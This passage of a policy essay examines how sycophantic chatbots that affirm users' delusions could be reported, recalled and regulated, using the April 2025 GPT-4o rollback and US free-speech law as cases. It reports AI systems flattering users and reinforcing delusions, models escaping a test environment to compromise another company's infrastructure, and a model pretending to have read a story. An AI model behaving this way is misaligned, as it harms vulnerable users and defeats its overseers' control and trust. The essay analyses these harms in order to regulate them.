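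The method is good because it distinguishes a more dangerous product from a more popular one, but the result is less convincing. The improvement comes from OpenAI's scores for its own models on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, and the researchers applied those scores to every chatbot. They also assumed that users talked about suicide as often in 2024 as in October 2025. The figures measure bad replies rather than injuries, so they can't show whether fewer people came to harm. The news databases contributed almost nothing, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this kind of harm is too private for incident reports to capture. They want surveys and data from the companies instead. Annual totals would also hide a short-lived fault, such as an update that a company withdrew within days.

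### Would current law require a report?

Several laws already require companies to report AI incidents. The table shows how they would apply to the case of the man in hospital, assuming his chatbot runs on one of the largest models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and when | Does it cover his psychosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health or certain other harms from a high-risk AI system | National authority, within 15 days (10 for a death) | No |
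| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control or certain security breaches | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | State officials, within 72 hours | No |
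| California SB 243 | None; companies file yearly figures on suicide referrals | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | No |

Article 73 comes closest to describing what happened to him. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts both a condition that requires a hospital stay and a "serious psychological disease" as serious harm to health. A psychological disease is serious if it interferes with significant activities, including day-to-day functioning. To establish the cause, the company need only find that the harm would probably not have happened without the incident. It must also tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation, which could preserve the faulty version in a sycophancy case.

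But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess credit. An ordinary chatbot or companion does not normally qualify. If a company sold its chatbot as a medical device, it would report most harm under medical-device rules.

Legislators have also postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay applies to the chapter of the Act that contains most high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

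The separate duty for general-purpose models is more promising. It became enforceable in August 2026 and applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must watch the news, research papers and incident databases, give users a way to report incidents, and send the authorities a root-cause analysis. They must also file updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

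The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, so the man's psychosis could qualify. But the company would still have to learn that he was in hospital and accept that its model was probably a cause. It could decide in good faith that he would have fallen ill anyway. A companion app that runs on its own small model would have no duty to report, even if its replies were worse.

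The AI Office has so far had to deal with more dramatic incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of another company's infrastructure, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office. Engineers notice a break-in like this, but no alarm alerts them when a chatbot agrees with a lonely user late at night.

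The thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exclude harm that reaches people one at a time, however many people it reaches. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Sixty separate suicides by users of the same sycophantic chatbot would not qualify. New York's legislature originally set the threshold for the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

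SB 243, which California enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots built on models of any size. Companies must publish a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The man's delusion wouldn't be included in that count because he never mentioned suicide. It is also debatable whether a general chatbot qualifies as a companion chatbot under the law.

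Even for suicide, the number of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company reports 50,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, it may have more users, more users in distress or a better detector. A company whose chatbot never detects suicidal users would report zero referrals. California could make the figures far more useful by also requiring companies to report their number of users and the results of a standard test of how often the chatbot misses a crisis.

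Britain has no equivalent of these laws. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to report AI incidents anywhere outside the EU, California and New York, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also lists China. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme to collect reports of mental harm from AI. That would be a sensible start, because British doctors already know how to use the scheme and it doesn't depend on the company finding out about the harm.

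### A reporting system for chatbots

Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring developers to report a short list of severe events, while users and businesses that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from penalties. Outside researchers would have access to anonymised data, and the government would send each report to the agency that already handles that kind of harm.

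They rightly argue that a regulator that asks for everything will be overwhelmed by trivial reports, so they recommend a short list. But their examples of severe events are safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches, and such a list would miss most sycophancy. Legislators would have to add deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions in which a clinician suspects that a chatbot played a part. Sending reports to existing agencies is harder still. Reports of a faulty AI feature in a medical device belong with the FDA, but no American agency has accepted responsibility for chatbots that make people ill, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission has expressly declined it.

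The proposal also gives the company too large a role for this kind of harm. A drug company hears about side effects from doctors, whereas a chatbot company may see only that a user has stopped logging in. Users are unreliable reporters while they are ill. In Morrin's data, 60 per cent of the accounts from relatives and others close to the user described a loss of insight, meaning that the user could not recognise that they were unwell, compared with 22 per cent of first-hand accounts. A useful system would therefore take reports directly from clinicians and families.

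Gailmard and colleagues admit that they have not solved the problem of base rates. Legislators could partly solve it by requiring every company to publish monthly figures on the number of users and hours of use for each version of its chatbot. People outside the company need these figures to turn a count of incidents into a rate, and the figures reveal nothing about any individual.

### Privacy, false alarms and fake reports

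The best evidence in the man's case is four months of his conversations, which include details of his fears and his marriage, and probably his employer's name. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data about harmful events with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that ended without harm. Researchers could learn from comparing these with the cases that ended badly. But even with the names removed, anyone who knows the couple could still recognise them from thousands of intimate messages. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) recommends that companies keep as little of this material as possible, which conflicts with an investigator's need for complete records.

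A regulator could reduce the conflict by asking for information in stages. The first report would contain only the chatbot's version, the dates, the type of harm and whether the chatbot had endorsed the user's belief. The regulator would ask for messages only if several reports pointed to the same fault, and would normally need the user's consent or a court order. The law should also make clear that a company has to report what it learns but doesn't have to search every conversation for signs of psychosis. Otherwise the law would put the vulnerable people it is meant to protect under surveillance, and some would stop confiding in anyone.

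False reports are easy to produce. A competitor, a prankster or someone hoping for a settlement could have a language model write 500 convincing accounts of delusion in an afternoon. Publicity and lawyers' advertisements also bring in sincere but doubtful claims, as they long have for drugs. Regulators can give more weight to reports that a clinician confirms. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests that companies could cryptographically sign their chatbots' replies, which would let an investigator check that a transcript is real, though not whether the user was ill or acting.

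Companies have an incentive to classify incidents as misuse. The Commission's draft guidance excludes incidents that result from a user's "wrong, unexpected use", and OpenAI has already argued in court that Adam Raine broke its terms by getting round its safeguards. A company that could classify every such case as misuse would have very little to report. Companies should have to report these cases anyway, so that the regulator can decide whether they were misuse.

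### Letters to users

The attorneys general wanted companies to notify users when their chatbots had exposed them to sycophantic or delusional output. Data-breach laws are the obvious model. Every American state requires businesses to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information, and the notices usually explain what happened, which information was involved and how people can protect themselves.

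After a sycophantic update, a company knows who used the faulty version but not which of them it harmed, whereas after a data breach it can generally work out whose records were copied. Suppose a company with 100 million users decides to write only to those who show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70,000 people in a given week at OpenAI's estimated rate. If its detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags just 1 per cent of everyone else, 63,000 of them will get a letter, but so will about a million other users, who will learn that the company's software flagged them as possibly psychotic or manic.

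The letter could also harm the person it is meant for. About a third of the 102 accounts of delusions that Morrin and colleagues studied involved beliefs about persecution. Someone who thinks he is under surveillance would learn from the letter that a large company really has been analysing his private conversations. Almost half of the accounts involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and users with that belief might conclude that the company was silencing a friend. Clinicians are generally wary of flatly contradicting a delusion, because the patient may hold on to it more firmly or stop trusting them.

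The same information could help someone who has begun to doubt. If the man has been telling himself that even a neutral machine agreed with him about his wife, it could help him to learn that this version agreed with almost everybody. The information could also be useful after he recovers. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, although drugs were the main cause of his illness. They suggest that clinicians discuss AI use with such patients when planning how to prevent a relapse. Unlike someone sending a letter, a psychiatrist can choose the right moment to raise the subject and see how the patient reacts.

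Companies should therefore start with a general notice to everyone who used the faulty version. It might read: "Between 10 February and 3 March, this chatbot was more likely than usual to agree with mistaken beliefs. If it helped you reach an important conclusion, consider checking it with someone you trust." Such a notice singles nobody out and doesn't require the company to diagnose users. If the company also publishes the notice, the man's wife and doctor can see it without the company telling them anything about him.

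Most people might ignore such a notice, and a few might take it badly. No trial appears to have tested one. Before making notices compulsory, a regulator could have a company send two versions to randomly chosen users who had shown no signs of crisis, and ask them a month later whether they had reconsidered anything the chatbot told them.

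## Can a chatbot be recalled?

After telling users about a fault, a company still has to remove it, and makers of household goods do so through a recall. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers has a great advantage over a heater manufacturer because it can replace the faulty version for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025. But a recall involves more than replacement, and replacing a chatbot doesn't change what its users have already come to believe.

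### What happens in an ordinary recall

A company that recalls a heater first stops selling it and tells shops to do the same. It then notifies owners, directly if it has their addresses and otherwise through the press, its website and social media. It offers them a free repair, a replacement or a refund. It also sends the Consumer Product Safety Commission monthly reports on how many heaters it has corrected, how many owners it has notified and whether anyone else has been hurt.

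Companies usually agree on these steps with the Commission's staff. If a company refuses, Congress does not require the Commission to compare the costs with the benefits before ordering a recall. Once a recall is ordered, the company must submit a plan for approval, and the Commission can change the plan if it isn't working.

The CPSC expects companies to use the word "recall" even for "updating" a product that consumers already own. If the law covered chatbots, replacing one version with another could count as a recall.

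Each step is different for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers. To stop sales, the company directs users to another version. It can notify everyone who has an account, and users get the remedy without doing anything. With household goods, many owners never respond, and the Commission's figures from 2017 suggested that companies had corrected only about 6 per cent of the recalled products that had reached consumers. For a chatbot, the correction rate would be close to 100 per cent at once, so a regulator would learn very little from it. The regulator would need to know whether the replacement behaves better and whether users are recovering.

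Refunds matter less because most users pay nothing and subscribers would get little back. VentureBeat gives the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription as $20 a month, so a refund for five days with a faulty version would be about $3.

### Five ways to correct a chatbot

"Recalling" a chatbot could mean any of five things, which differ in how much they remove.

| Action | What the company does | Example | Main weakness |
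|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Changes the instructions or filters but keeps the model | OpenAI's new instructions for GPT-4o, April 2025 | The trained tendency remains |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version | GPT-4o, a day later | Any older faults come back |
| Removal of a feature | Switches off one function | Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | Some users relied on it |
| Restriction | Excludes certain users | Character.AI and minors, November 2025 | The company must identify them |
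| Withdrawal | Stops offering the model | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | The model's benefits go too |

The choice of remedy should depend on the cause of the fault. If a chatbot flatters people because of its training, new instructions may hide the tendency without removing it. If the fault comes mainly from stored information about the user, the company could switch off the memory and keep the model.

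### Cars that get their recalls overnight

Carmakers already carry out recalls by software update. In October 2021 Tesla released new driver-assistance software to some owners. Cars began giving false collision warnings, and some braked unexpectedly. Tesla withdrew the software within hours and soon sent a corrected version. It then filed a recall covering 11,704 cars, although nearly all of them already had the correction and Tesla knew of no crashes. The filing created a public record of the fault, its cause and the number of cars affected, and Tesla had to notify the owners.

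Earlier that month, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had asked Tesla why it hadn't filed a recall for a different update, which helped cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles. The regulator maintained that a carmaker must file a recall when it corrects a safety defect, even if it does so remotely. A similar rule for chatbots would prevent a company from replacing a dangerous version without disclosing it.

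The regulator also checks whether updates work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers. Four months later the regulator opened an investigation into the remedy, because updated cars had continued to crash. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. ChatGPT users can also adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A regulator that ordered a company to make its chatbot less warm would have to decide whether users could turn the warmth back up.

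### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its automated tests had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

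The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to flatter users will get good ratings in such a trial because of the flattery.

OpenAI already had written rules against sycophancy, but it wasn't testing for compliance with them before each release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for model behaviour had "an entire section" on avoiding sycophancy.

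By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

This correction was very fast and complete by the standards of household goods, but the notice to users was much weaker. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called sycophantic conversations "uncomfortable, unsettling" and said they could cause distress. Only the second post, on 2 May, mentioned mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Neither post advised users to reconsider anything the chatbot had told them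 that week.

Such advice could have mattered to many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. At the rate OpenAI estimated later that year, about 350,000 of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though nobody knows how many of them the update made worse.

The rollback also restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that may itself have had serious faults. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so if his parents' allegations are correct, the rollback would not have removed the faults they describe.

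OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to publish known limitations with each update. The promises were sensible, but OpenAI set no failure rate at which it would block a release, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept its promise to do so.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all" and that the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, with old conversations opening in the new model. Many users protested. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers, and he later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

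OpenAI then limited the restored GPT-4o. From September, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). This combined a patch with a restriction, because it withdrew GPT-4o from the conversations where a bad reply could do most damage and left it available for the rest. OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to subscribers even though it has described GPT-5 as better at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

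OpenAI's final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT took effect on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it removed the model because newer models had improved and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. On a service with 800 million weekly users, it could be as many as 800,000 people, and most of the other users couldn't have chosen GPT-4o because they weren't paying subscribers.

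Businesses had longer to adapt. Those with custom chatbots inside ChatGPT kept GPT-4o until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers who used the version closest to ChatGPT's got three months' notice of its removal, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI says they can use two older versions until 14 January 2027, so another company could still offer the public a companion built on GPT-4o eleven months after it left ChatGPT.

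| Element of a recall | April 2025 rollback | February 2026 retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Company stopped supplying the version | Yes | In ChatGPT, but not to developers |
| Company named a hazard | Yes, mildly at first | No |
| Notice | Public posts after the correction | Public post 15 days before |
| Remedy | Earlier version | Newer models |
| Regulator approved the plan | No | No |
| Published evidence that users were safer | No | No |
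| Measurable conditions for return | No | No |

The rollback was effectively a recall, though it was neither called one nor supervised as one. The retirement was an ordinary business decision, although many people experienced it as something much worse.

### How users reacted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of being "in full grief mode" and wishing for a chance to say goodbye. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or fair treatment (28 per cent against 15 per cent), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Giving people more choice might therefore reduce their anger but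 have little effect on their grief.

The protest continued for months. Wu collected 61,846 posts written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or an established relationship, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2 per cent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

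These studies can't show how common such distress was. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts and Wu studied posts from 6,270. People who join a campaign to save a model are likely to be unusually attached to it, but they are also the people most likely to suffer when a company withdraws it.

Earlier changes to companion chatbots produced similar reactions. Lai describes studies of two cases. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users compared the change to their companion's death. After another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some of its users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Users who did this after a safety recall could end up with the same persona on a more dangerous model.

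None of this research measured whether withdrawing a chatbot led to psychiatric illness or suicide attempts. A regulator should monitor for these possible harms, particularly among people who had used the chatbot to cope with a crisis.

### Character.AI and minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos and stories. They could also read their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

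This was gentler than OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o, because teenagers had almost four weeks to adjust. It is also the best example of a company removing a risky function only from the group it was most worried about. But nobody has published a comparison of how the teenagers fared before and after, so the gradual limit is plausible but untested.

Restricting minors' access also depends on knowing who the minors are. Suppose a service has 20 million users, 2 million of them under 18. If its age check identifies 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults, 200,000 minors will keep their access and 900,000 adults will lose theirs. The company would have to offer those adults a way to prove their age, and some would rather leave than hand over an identity document.

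### What a correction can't reach

Replacing a chatbot doesn't undo what it has already said. A man whose chatbot agreed for four months that his wife was recording him may still be certain of it after the chatbot is corrected, and he can still reread the old replies.

The error may also persist after the model is corrected. If the chatbot's memory contains the note "the user's wife is secretly recording him", the corrected model will receive that note as background to each new conversation. If the user reopens an old conversation, the model will read the earlier replies before writing its own. A full correction would therefore have to cover stored memories and old conversations as well as the model. The company could label the affected conversations and stop the chatbot from drawing on them, but deleting them would destroy the user's record and possibly the evidence for a lawsuit.

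Withdrawing a chatbot gradually may help attached users, but it leaves everyone exposed to the fault for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty version causes 30 extra hospital admissions a week, and that withdrawing it abruptly would cause 100 more among people who depend on it. A four-week taper might halve those 100 to 50, but if use fell steadily to zero over that time, the fault would cause another 60. The taper would then lead to 10 more admissions than abrupt withdrawal, though with a milder fault it could lead to fewer. A taper makes most sense when the hazard is attachment itself and least when the chatbot is reinforcing delusions.

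Users' attachment to a chatbot can also make a recall politically difficult. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* cites one researcher's warning that a model's skill at emotional attunement may lead users to oppose its removal. Users' protests brought GPT-4o back within days. Regulators should take protests seriously as good evidence that people value a product, but protests do little to show that it is safe.

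A rollback removes the newer version's improvements as well as its faults, and a new model may be less sycophantic but make more factual errors. One Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement (2026)* complained that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story. A single complaint proves little, but it shows why a company should test a replacement for more than the fault it is meant to fix. In its *Recall Checklist*, CPSC tells companies to test a repair or replacement as part of any recall.

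Correcting a companion chatbot may remove what people were paying for. When the Commission decides whether a recall plan is still appropriate, the US statute requires it to consider whether a repair or replacement "changes the intended functionality of the product". A heater still heats the room after its thermostat is replaced, but a companion chatbot that no longer expresses affection may be useless to its owner, who would have a reasonable claim to a refund instead.

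Open-weight models present a different difficulty because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's replies, for anyone to download and run. "You can't roll these things back," Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said after OpenAI's rollback. The developer can stop distributing a faulty version, publish a warning and release a better one, but it can't delete copies from other people's computers and may not know who has them. Some of those people will have modified the model and passed it on under another name.

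A recall could still reach many of the people affected. Most people use chatbots through a website or an app, and a regulator could order the businesses behind those services to stop offering the faulty weights. American law already prohibits selling a product that is subject to a recall agreed with the Commission. Such an order would leave private copies in use, just as most recalls of household goods leave some of the recalled products in use. These copies have some value to investigators, who can run the faulty version long after its developer has withdrawn it.

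### What a recall order would have to specify

The attorneys general did not specify what should trigger a recall. A regulator could use the standard test suggested earlier, which allows a chatbot to affirm delusions in at most 3 per cent of conversations, and require the company to act if its chatbot fails twice. The regulator should order the least disruptive action that brings the rate within the limit. A patch would be enough if the patched chatbot passed the test, and the company would have to withdraw the chatbot only if no available version passed.

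The order would also have to come quickly. If the required hearing took six months and the fault caused 30 extra hospital admissions a week, there would be about 780 extra admissions before it ended. A court order halting distribution during the case would initially last no more than 30 days. Legislators could let the regulator order a temporary rollback of a chatbot, because returning to a version the company ran a month earlier is a small burden compared with emptying a warehouse.

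The test needs to be large enough to show that the correction works. If the corrected version affirmed delusions in 20 of 1,000 conversations, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.1 per cent, which is over the limit. With 40 failures in 2,000 conversations, the highest plausible rate falls to 2.7 per cent. Like the routine tests, this test should use conversations that the company hasn't seen. It should also include medical emergencies and ordinary requests for help, in case the company has reduced one fault by creating another. After the correction, monthly reports should cover new injuries and complaints as well as repeated test results.

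The notice should appear inside the chatbot before the user's next conversation, and it should use the word "recall". The Commission insists on that word in its own announcements and rejects wording that plays down the danger. Notices for household goods also give the dates of sale, the number of units and any known injuries. A chatbot company could expand the general notice suggested earlier to include the number of people who used the faulty version and instructions for reviewing or deleting stored memories.

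Support should depend on what people are losing. Lai suggests "end-of-life" arrangements such as archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. An archive is useful after almost any recall. Continued access suits a retirement like GPT-4o's, but it would defeat the purpose of a recall for delusion reinforcement, and transferring a persona to a new model might transfer the delusion too. For people who relied on the chatbot in a crisis, the order could require the company to pay for a helpline during the first weeks. The helpline should have human staff, because someone grieving for a chatbot may not want to talk about the loss with another one.

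Finally, the order should set the conditions under which the company could bring back the chatbot or feature. The company might have to pass the same tests, release the new version to a small random group first, and show that this group had no more crises than other users. The conditions should also bind anyone who buys the company.

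## Do free-speech and platform-immunity laws stand in the way?

A US company ordered to recall its chatbot for agreeing too readily with users would probably challenge the order in court. It would mainly argue that the order violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict freedom of speech. It might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

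Free-speech and platform-immunity laws are obstacles mainly in the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but lets governments restrict it where necessary to protect health, and the EU's immunity for online hosts covers only information that users supply. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were the company's own expression. In the United States, treating a chatbot's replies as the company's own expression would weaken the company's claim to immunity but strengthen its claim to free-speech protection.

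### Why replies might count as speech

The First Amendment may protect a chatbot's replies, since it covers much more than speeches and newspapers. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects video games, even though the player helps to determine what happens. Character.AI's lawyers likened its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in games in the Garcia case, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The Court also held in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that a platform can be exercising free speech when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A company that writes rules for its chatbot's replies and trains it to follow them seems to have at least as good a claim to protection.

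Users also have a right to receive speech. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision rested on the readers' rights, whether or not the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, it may not matter that a chatbot isn't a person. According to the Free Speech Center, the judge in Garcia said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it.

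The free-speech argument is strongest when a regulator objects to a chatbot validating a user's belief. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change young clients' sexual orientation or gender identity. In Chiles v. Salazar (March 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a counsellor who only talked to her clients. It held that the ban, as applied to her, "censors speech based on viewpoint", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. Courts must therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A rule that let a chatbot question a user's belief but not affirm it would also favour one viewpoint.

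Colorado argued that its conversion therapy law regulated professional conduct, but the Supreme Court majority rejected this, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* concludes that a government can't avoid the First Amendment by relabelling speech as conduct. Companies would argue that calling a chatbot's speech "behavioural design" is the same kind of relabelling.

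The fact that the belief is false doesn't help much either. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about having won military medals, and refused to create a general exception for false statements. The free-speech group FIRE made a similar objection to a New York proposal that would hold companies liable for misleading or harmful chatbot replies, calling it a "breathtakingly broad 'misinformation' bill".

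Strict scrutiny also requires strong evidence. California defended its law on violent video games with studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court in Brown found that the studies showed, at best, a correlation with tiny effects. The randomised trials of sycophantic chatbots are better evidence, but they measured attitudes rather than illness. A state that had to meet this standard today would probably lose.

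### Regulating how the system is built

One reply is that a chatbot's output isn't speech, because nobody means it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the judge in Garcia for leaving that possibility open, and the criticism is fair. If the output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise the president.

A better reply is that the law may regulate how a company trains and builds a system, regardless of what the system says. In Moody, the Supreme Court expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, giving people what they seem to want without applying the platform's own standards. A chatbot that has learned from thumbs-up ratings to agree with everybody is quite similar to such a feed.

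The company's intentions could therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 broke the company's own written rules, and it would be odd to protect an accident as the company's opinion. A company that deliberately designs a companion chatbot to always take the user's side has a stronger claim that the behaviour is expression. Free-speech law might then give the most protection to companies that intended the behaviour.

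Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the companies' position. In 2025 the Court upheld age checks on pornography sites and a law forcing the sale of TikTok. In both cases it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. These decisions help a state defend age checks more than they help it defend a rule about what a chatbot may tell an adult.

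It is also unclear how far Chiles reaches. The majority described its ruling as narrow, but litigants are already using it in other disputes, according to *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026).

### Memory, session length and claims to be human

Memory is the easiest of a chatbot's features to regulate. A law requiring companies to leave memory off until the user turned it on would apply equally to conversations about tax, poetry and conspiracies. A company challenging such a law might cite Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) presents that case as a difficulty for California's restrictions on using children's data. But Vermont's law singled out drug marketers and their message,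 and a rule about memory needn't single out any message.

Limits on session length are harder to defend. The best case against them is in Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review a Nevada lawsuit over features such as endless scrolling. Meta argues that deciding how much to show people is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's decision to add a section. This argument has some force, because a law limiting newspapers to 20 pages would plainly be unconstitutional. A two-hour daily limit on adults' conversations would apply whatever the chatbot said, so a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny. The state would still struggle to justify the limit, because the Meta researchers found that a long conversation didn't by itself make chatbots more agreeable.

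States have more freedom to protect children, but the best-known protection is voluntary. Meta agreed in its August settlement to a "hard cap" on children's daily use of Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026; later reports put the total at $18 billion). A company can agree to restrictions that a state couldn't impose, so the settlement doesn't show that a compulsory cap would survive a court challenge.

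The New York bill that FIRE criticised would require some companion chatbots to shut down for 24 hours whenever they detected possible thoughts of self-harm. This rule is easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than a fixed time limit because the user's words would trigger the shutdown. The shutdown would also cut users off at a dangerous moment.

A chatbot's claim to be human is speech, but it can be regulated fairly easily because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. A jeweller who sells glass as diamond can't use free speech as a defence. Several states already treat failure to tell users that they aren't talking to a person as a form of consumer deception, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Disclosure rules need an exception for fiction. A user who asks a chatbot to play a medieval queen doesn't want it to announce that it is software, but if he stops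 the game and sincerely asks whether he is talking to a person, it should answer truthfully.

### Agreement with a false belief

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is the hardest feature to classify because it is visible only in what the chatbot says. An engineer can find a memory setting without reading any conversations, but to identify sycophancy, someone has to read the chatbot's replies and decide that it agrees too much.

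A regulator could avoid taking sides by testing messages in pairs. In both messages, a man describes the same ambiguous evidence, but in one he says his wife is secretly recording him and in the other he says she isn't. If the chatbot agrees with him both times, its answers follow his opinion rather than the evidence. A limit on how often chatbots do this would favour neither belief, and the regulator wouldn't need to decide whether the wife is recording him.

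Officials would still have to read the replies, but that needn't make the rule content-based. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), a city treated billboards differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same site. The Supreme Court held that the city's rule wasn't content-based merely because officials had to read a sign to apply it.

However, a chatbot could pass the paired test by telling the man his wife was recording him whichever view he took, and it might be the more dangerous product. It would fail a test made up of delusional messages, but officials would then be choosing which beliefs count as delusions. If they included a man who believes that God has chosen him as a prophet, the company could object on religious grounds as well. Officials would be wise to leave out religious and political beliefs and test claims about the user's own life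 that a clinician would recognise as signs of illness. That rule would be narrower, but a court might still find that it discriminates by viewpoint.

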